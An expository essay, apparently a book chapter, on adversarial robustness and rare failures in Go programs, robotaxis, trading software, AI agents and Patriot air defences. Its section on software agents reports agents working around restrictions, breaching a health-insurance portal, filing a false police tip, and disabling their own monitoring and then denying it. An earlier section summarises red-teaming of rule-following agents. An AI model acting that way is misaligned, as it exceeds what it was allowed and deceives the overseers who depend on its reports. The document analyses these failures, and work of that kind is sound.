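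Deeper search also helped more after the nine rounds than before. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training did not raise that rate. The original attacker had quickly progressed from beating KataGo at low visits to beating it at high ones. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they retrained their attacker against the KataGo of May 2023. After retraining that used about half as much computing as its first training, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97.3 percent against the undefended program. They consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

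That would be enough for many uses, since few people will spend more on an attack than they can gain from it. It would be less reassuring if the attacker were a government. The search also only has to be done once, because a human expert was able to learn several of the new attacks and carry them out by hand, as Pelrine had done with the first.

### Other superhuman players

Few other superhuman programs have faced this kind of test. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game in which each player sees only part of the map and tries to capture the other's base. The program learned by playing against the current version of itself for seven days on four graphics processors. In spring 2026, the researchers entered one unchanged copy in the public rankings for two months. It won 82.5 percent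 of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. Including some later games, it beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

These excellent results measure average performance. Straka and colleagues report no test in which an opponent trained against a frozen copy, so the program's worst-case performance is unknown. One of the two top players played the program 256 times and still lost about three games in four. This is mild evidence that the program has no obvious weakness, though KataGo also had no obvious weakness after several years of games with people.

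Some earlier game programs trained against opponents designed to exploit them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned in a league that included such "exploiters". Straka and colleagues show that a program can reach the top of a human ranking without this resource-intensive training. Exploiters may still be needed, because they might matter most for situations that human opponents never create.

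Searching for weak points also takes fewer resources than it used to. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for varied game situations in which a player does badly, without training an opponent. It works with any type of program.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Some theorists argue that a system cannot always be both highly accurate and hard to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a simple artificial task. Suppose a program has to decide whether a machine part is sound or faulty. It has one strong clue, which is right 95 percent of the time and which an attacker cannot reverse, and 900 weak clues, each right only 54 percent of the time.

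A program that averages the weak clues is right about 99.9 percent of the time, because their errors cancel out. But each weak clue is so faint that a small nudge can reverse its usual direction. An attacker who nudges all 900 slightly reverses the average and makes the program wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. A program that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

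No cleverer combination of the clues avoids the problem. If the strong clue is right with probability p (at least one half), and a program is wrong on a share δ of ordinary cases, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

If the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time (p = 0.95), a program that is right on 99 percent of ordinary parts can be right on at most 19 percent of attacked ones. A sound part under attack has a strong clue pointing to "sound" and weak clues pointing to "faulty", so it looks exactly like an ordinary faulty part whose strong clue is wrong. A program with 99 percent accuracy must call at least four in five of those ordinary parts faulty, so it makes the same call about the sound parts under attack.

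In this example, the attacker changes the evidence about the part without changing the part. That is impossible in Go, because the whole position is visible. The best move in a position is the same whether the position arose by chance or an attacker steered the game there. A program that learned to judge rings correctly would not have to play worse in other positions, and a perfect player would be impossible to exploit. Tseng and colleagues therefore expected Go to be one of the easiest settings in which to achieve robustness, and the theorem cannot explain why their defences failed.

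In practice, training on rare positions can still weaken a network's performance on common ones, because its size and amount of training are limited. KataGo's developers used very few ring positions partly to protect its normal play, while Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength. Sagawa and colleagues showed in their experiments with birds and hair colour that the loss need not be large.

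### What the attacker needs

The attackers in the Go experiments could have KataGo evaluate any position as often as they liked, while KataGo stayed the same, though they could not read the numbers inside its network. Anyone who can download, buy or steal a program can get this kind of access. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious ones and change the model before an attack is ready. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt while the attacker is still learning, but did not test any.

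Keeping a program private gives only partial protection, because an attacker can practise on a public program and then use the same attack on the private one. For example, people have beaten FineArt, a private program, with the ring attack.

A lost game of Go also does no harm. In the crane example's terms, the attacker raised q, the share of bad cases, almost to 1, but L, the extra loss from each bad case, was close to zero. With the same q, a program that controlled something dangerous would be a disaster unless its operators could limit L, for instance with an emergency stop. We can't tell from the Go results how often anyone could raise q this much outside a game. A saboteur in a port has to get past guards and may have only one chance, while the Go attacker could lose thousands of games in private, using nothing but computing time. But a Go player can only place one stone at a time or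 pass, and there are far more ways to interfere with a crane.

### Language models and image classifiers

Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training has had some success with image classifiers but takes a lot of computing power. Tseng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that image classifiers and language models still failed catastrophically on inputs designed to fool them.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested customer-service AI agents that have to follow a company's rules. It compared several defences, first with ordinary simulated users and then with an automated attacker that knew the rules and planned how to get around them. With ordinary users, the better defences stayed ahead of the others however many tries the users had. The attacker's success rate rose steeply with each additional try against every defence, and by the fourth try it was above 80 percent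 against even the strongest defence.

A defence can reach that figure while stopping most individual attempts. If each try had an independent one in three chance of success, at least one of four tries would succeed about 80 percent of the time. The study tested agents from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks for longer. Still, a company that compared defences by their results with ordinary users would have seen a clear winner, but its choice would have made little difference after four tries by a determined attacker.

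## The record of self-driving cars, trading programs and software agents

Robotaxis mostly face ordinary traffic rather than opponents trying to defeat them, and they have now driven far enough for their crash rates to be statistically meaningful. Their record is the best evidence so far that a machine can do less harm than people at a dangerous everyday job. Robotaxis have also made some odd mistakes, often in several cars at once.

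### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
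|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The difference depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48 percent, probably because a robotaxi can do little about the driver behind it.

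The first row of the table is based on very few serious crashes. The published percentages imply three, where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes, so it weighted each district by how much Waymo's cars drive there. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The other two rows have no such correction, so their human crash rates are probably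 too low.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often. Their estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate. However, there were only three such crashes, and the interval ran from 62 percent lower to 3.7 times as high.

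Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they sometimes disagree on how much less. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, because they used police reports from the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. Waymo's current rate there is 90 percent below the first figure and about 47 percent below the second, so 90 percent is not a precise measure of its advantage.

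Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from several driverless operators with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars reduce the harm per crash without changing how often crashes happen. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did.

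### Too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference between its death rate and that of human drivers, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found on ordinary streets, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could have had at most one for its count to be significantly lower by the usual 95 percent test. Any of Waymo's three serious crashes could have been fatal.

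Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that people had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but the simulation includes only crashes that people have had, so it cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

The comparisons also leave out freeways, because Waymo had driven few miles on them. Some of its most worrying mistakes of 2026 happened there.

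### One mistake, thousands of cars

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on while the lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the cause was a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Combined with an older feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses, the change made a stopped car calculate that it was in the way and should move.

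All 3,067 cars with that software had the fault. NHTSA (2025) describes one that stopped, then steered around the front of a bus and passed close to children who were getting off. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. Police issued 12 citations in about seven weeks. The fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, so that was about one citation per million miles. A fault that causes violations so rarely would hardly affect Waymo's crash rates even if it lasted for years.

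A national association of school-transport officials estimates that human drivers in the United States also illegally pass stopped school buses, about 40 million times a year, or more than ten times per million miles driven. This estimate is not really comparable with the robotaxi figure, since most violations never lead to a citation. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that the robotaxis were worse than people at stopping for school buses. The clearer difference is that the robotaxis all failed in the same way at the same time.

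When cars share the same software, one update should fix a fault in all of them. Waymo's engineers traced the problem in October 2025 and updated every car between 5 and 17 November, faster than any safety campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers. But the update did not end the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents known to NHTSA had happened after the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) notes Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citation since March.

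NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records five Waymo cars driving past closure signs into freeway roadworks around Phoenix on 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

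By the autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) counts at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and reports that three more cars entered a coned-off lane after another software update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) says three cars entered a closed lane on 5 November, before that update, so either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state banned the company from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and recalled the software, though it had no remedy ready. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according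 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo was able to limit where its cars went more quickly than it could improve how they drove. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down, and still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company restricted all 3,791 driverless cars that same day, keeping them off higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo did this before a permanent fix had been developed.

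Some alarming cases do not point to a fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) says the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Federal investigators are still looking into whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

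### The Cruise dragging and the San Francisco power cut

The worst injury in this record involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before it stopped. Its software then misread the collision as an impact from the side and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath the car.

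Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road for other traffic. A human driver who had just run over someone would very probably have stayed put, suspecting that the person was still under the car. The Cruise car did not infer this and followed its rule to pull over, and its designers had evidently not provided for the case.

Only one car dragged anyone, but the whole fleet had the same flaw, so Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. California had already suspended the company's permits, partly because Cruise had not been open with officials about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Uber suspended its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, resumed them that December, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Teoh and colleagues blame these two crashes for a loss of public confidence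 and the end of both programmes.

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars failed together even though each was behaving much as intended. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. Cars waited in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

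Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, five requests come in each minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises that to 50, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are stopped in the street. Testing one car at one dead traffic light would not reveal this backlog. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross intersections with less help.

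### The case for early deployment

Waymo cites a RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They tried hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly every case over the short term and in every case over the long term, when the difference was often more than half a million lives.

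In simplified form, the number of deaths in a year is

M × ((1 − s)h + sa)

where M is the total miles driven, s is the share driven by machines, and h and a are the death rates per mile for humans and machines. The early policy raises s sooner. It also lowers a sooner, because developers learn from the miles their cars drive.

An early fleet of self-driving cars could have a low average death rate for years before its first disaster involving many cars at once. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year. One software fault or cyberattack per decade that killed 4,000 people would cancel that out. If the cars were 80 percent safer, as Waymo's injury figures would suggest if they carried over to deaths, they would save about 3,200 lives a year, and a disaster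 each decade would have to kill 32,000 people to cancel that out.

So the argument is fragile for cars that barely beat people and rather strong for cars that beat them by a wide margin. Fleet size also matters, because a fault shared by every car can do more damage in a larger fleet. Waymo's November recall covered about 4,400 cars, few enough to limit the damage from such a fault. A fleet that did a tenth of the country's driving would be far larger, which is a reason to start early with a small fleet and find out how it fails before expanding it.

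The record also casts some doubt on the assumption that cars steadily improve. The school-bus fault appeared only after an update. After their worst crashes, Uber and Cruise kept their cars off public roads for months, resumed only on a limited scale, and later gave up their programmes. A model in which deployment continues whatever happens therefore overstates the benefit of starting with a barely adequate car. But waiting also leaves people to be hurt in crashes that a robotaxi would have avoided, and these victims are much harder to notice because no crash investigation identifies them.

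### The flash crash of May 2010

Trading programs can do damage before a person understands that anything is wrong. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs that day's trading. Traders were already nervous when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the main American share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

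Fast trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The high volume made the market appear able to absorb large sales, but few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same firm took price and time into account and lasted more than five hours.

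Each program followed its own rule as designed, and the rules worked well enough on ordinary days. The failure came from how the programs interacted, so testing each one separately could not have revealed it. As prices fell, other firms switched off their systems to check what was happening, which left even fewer buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

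The one large seller's share of the blame is still disputed. The exchange that handled the futures argued that the firm's sales were too small a part of the trading to explain the fall. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to fraud that included trying to make other traders' programs react by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He did this on the day of the crash, but most researchers doubt that he caused it alone. His method was an early example of an adversary exploiting how trading programs process market data.

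### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, started using new code to handle customers' orders. As Srivastava and Sah recount, the change reactivated dormant code, which caused the firm to lose 440 million dollars in 45 minutes.

The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes how the failure happened. A technician was supposed to copy new code to eight servers but missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same signal that had once switched that function on. The old function split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop when the large order was complete. But Knight had moved the code that kept count years before, so the function kept sending orders. It made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

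Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but nobody treated them as alarms. When the losses began, the engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on all eight servers instead of one, and the losses grew faster.

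Srivastava and Sah estimate that being able to halt trading within five minutes and requiring human approval for unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about 74 million dollars. The estimate deserves little weight because they assumed the probabilities instead of measuring them, and inferred a 98 percent chance of failure from a single failure. A simpler calculation also supports being able to halt trading quickly. Knight lost almost 10 million dollars a minute on average, so at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about 50 million.

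### Circuit breakers

The fall in the futures market on 6 May 2010 ended after an automatic five-second pause. The exchange's system stopped trading because it had detected that further orders would push the price down too far and too fast. During the pause, some sellers held back and buyers returned. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

A rule of this kind is called a *circuit breaker*. It only needs to detect that losses or prices have passed a limit, so it can work without identifying the cause of a problem. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the flash crash of 2010 did not trigger them because the first threshold was then a 10 percent fall in the Dow. Today trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. Individual shares have their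 own limits. For most large companies, the price may move no more than 5 percent from its average over the last five minutes, and if it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

A circuit breaker helps only if it responds to the kind of failure that occurs. The market-wide breaker responds to a falling market, which did not cause Knight's losses, so it did not help the firm. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

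Circuit breakers can also cause problems. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. Once prices neared a limit, traders rushed to sell while they still could. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator withdrew the rule. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual American shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. But the American market-wide breaker paused trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened each time without a repeat of the 2010 flash crash.

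A circuit breaker needs a safe state to stop in. An exchange can close for 15 minutes at a modest cost. Waymo's cars stopped during the power cut and became obstacles, and a car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash. In the "flash war" that some armed forces fear, automated weapons on both sides would escalate faster than people could intervene, and no central authority could halt both sides at once, as an exchange can halt all its traders.

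### Software agents on real websites

AI agents can now use websites and write and run code. In 2026, two of their makers disclosed cases in which agents acted on the live internet in ways nobody had intended. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

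On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and everyday internal work. Some of the websites were run by American government agencies. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it apparently misled no one, but the police objected that the tip took two months to detect and report.

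The known harm from these cases is small, and Anthropic called the impact minimal. The delays in detection are more troubling. Knight's staff knew within minutes that they were losing money, though not why. A false tip or unauthorised access to a database produces no such immediate warning, and an agent that has found a way around one restriction can use it again for weeks. After its review, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's flood restrictions, this measure applied to every copy at once and did not require understanding the cause.

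Neither company's disclosures give a failure rate, because they don't include the total number of runs in which something could have gone wrong. If the 19 OpenAI cases came from 10,000 comparable runs, the rate would be about one in 500, which would be alarming in an office assistant. If they came from 100 million, it would be about one in five million, which might well be better than a human contractor could manage.

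Even a full count of runs would not be enough, because someone has to notice a failure before it can enter the record. If a company finds k failures in n runs and detects a share d of all failures, the true rate is roughly

k / (dn)

The disclosures also don't reveal how often agents' failures are detected, and agents may make detection less likely. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. For robotaxis, a federal rule requires companies to report crashes, Waymo publishes its mileage, and the police keep records of human drivers. No comparable set of records exists for agents, or for the office workers whose tasks they are taking over.

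## Air defence accidents and autonomous weapons in war

Armed forces hold formal inquiries after serious accidents, so they have better records of rare failures than the makers of software agents do. Several of these inquiries concern the Patriot, an air defence missile system in US Army use since the early 1980s. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and eight launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the sky, classifies each as an aircraft or a type of missile, and either recommends firing or fires by itself, depending on the mode. The system has failed in ways that no enemy had planned. In 1991 a battery failed to fire at an enemy missile, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

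### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the air base there but did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be a moment later. It then processes only the radar signals from a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth is an endless fraction in binary, as one third is in decimal, so the computer cut it short. The auditors' figures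 fit a stored value of about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1. There are 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, so after t hours the clock was wrong by

36,000 × t × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.0034t seconds

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A 55-metre shift was 20 percent of the range gate, which implies a gate about 275 metres wide. After about 20 hours the shift exceeded half that width, putting the missile outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

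The error should have mattered less than it did, because the computer needed only the short interval between two detections, and two times that are wrong by the same amount give the right interval. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the errors did not cancel because programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the software. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

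Engineers had designed the Patriot for Europe, where it would shoot at aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour and move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. This was a distribution shift, and more tests of the original kind would not have revealed the danger, because the range gate is only 14 metres off after each two-hour run.

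Israeli users warned the army on 11 February that they had seen the 20 percent shift after eight hours of continuous use. American officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February, but they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for that long. Nobody used the Israeli figure to calculate when a battery would become useless. On 21 February the army told crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

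A working battery might not have saved the soldiers. The Patriot's project manager said that the system had succeeded against 70 percent of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that the two main documents he cited did not support this claim. A congressional panel concluded that Patriots had destroyed at most four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). If the panel was right, a working battery would have had less than a one in ten chance of stopping the missile. Dhahran is therefore a poor example of a rare failure in an otherwise excellent system, though it is good evidence of how a tiny fault can stay hidden.

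### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriots did much better against missiles during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

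The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a long chain of causes. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. A friendly aircraft is supposed to answer a coded radio query, but the Tornado did not, probably because of a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little idea of what else was in the sky.

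The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

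There are two accounts of how the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the military's findings. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Scharre's account, the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator, unaware or forgetting that the battery was in automatic mode, switched it to "ready", and it fired. The missile it launched may have locked on to the F/A-18 because the jet was nearby.

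Theodore Postol, a missile expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered an unconfirmed explanation that could fit both accounts. He told MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together may have picked up each other's radar signals and displayed targets that weren't there. If the same interference misled both batteries, the second one's report provided almost no confirmation of the first.

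### What to divide the mistakes by

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and two of these were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) calls this 18 percent rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an army study of the system's human operators. With only 11 engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

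The rate is very different when calculated per friendly flight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriots shot down one in 20,500, so by this measure the system was right about 99.995 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the Patriot's accuracy, since many of those aircraft were never near a battery.

The two rates differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the Patriots intercept all nine missiles and shoot down a share f of friendly flights, the share of engagements that are mistakes is

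41,000f / (41,000f + 9)

To bring the share of engagements that were mistakes down to 1 percent, f would have to fall to about one in 450,000, which is 22 times lower than it was. The Patriot's automation makes more sense when there are many more enemy missiles. With 900 instead of nine, and the same two friendly aircraft lost, the formula gives a mistake in only about 0.2 percent of engagements. The Defense Science Board noted that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the war the crews were in, and recommended giving operators more control.

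Testing had already revealed some of these weaknesses, and better tests would not have saved the three airmen unless someone had acted on the results. Hawley writes that earlier trials had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that the army never fully fixed the problem and did not cover it in training. The radio query system had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had repaired it.

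### People shoot at their own side too

The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt. People have made such mistakes in more recent wars too. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If that is right, a human pilot may have destroyed more friendly aircraft in one morning than all the Patriots did in the 2003 invasion.

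*Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East through "incorrect targeting". In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Task & Purpose reports that navy investigators called the incident "preventable" and thought that physical and psychological factors may have kept the sailors on watch from understanding the situation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* points to many causes, some systemic. As with Air France Flight 447, it is hard to separate human failure from equipment failure.

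These cases show that automation did not create the problem of friendly fire, but they cannot be used to calculate a human error rate, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft the same pilots and crews met without firing. Failing to stop an attack also kills people. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone that no radar had detected killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Stricter rules on firing would not have prevented those deaths, but they would lead to others if they delayed a shot at a real missile.

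### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents like the two shootdowns are a normal product of systems that are both *complex*, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In such a system, minor faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster, even if everyone involved is competent.

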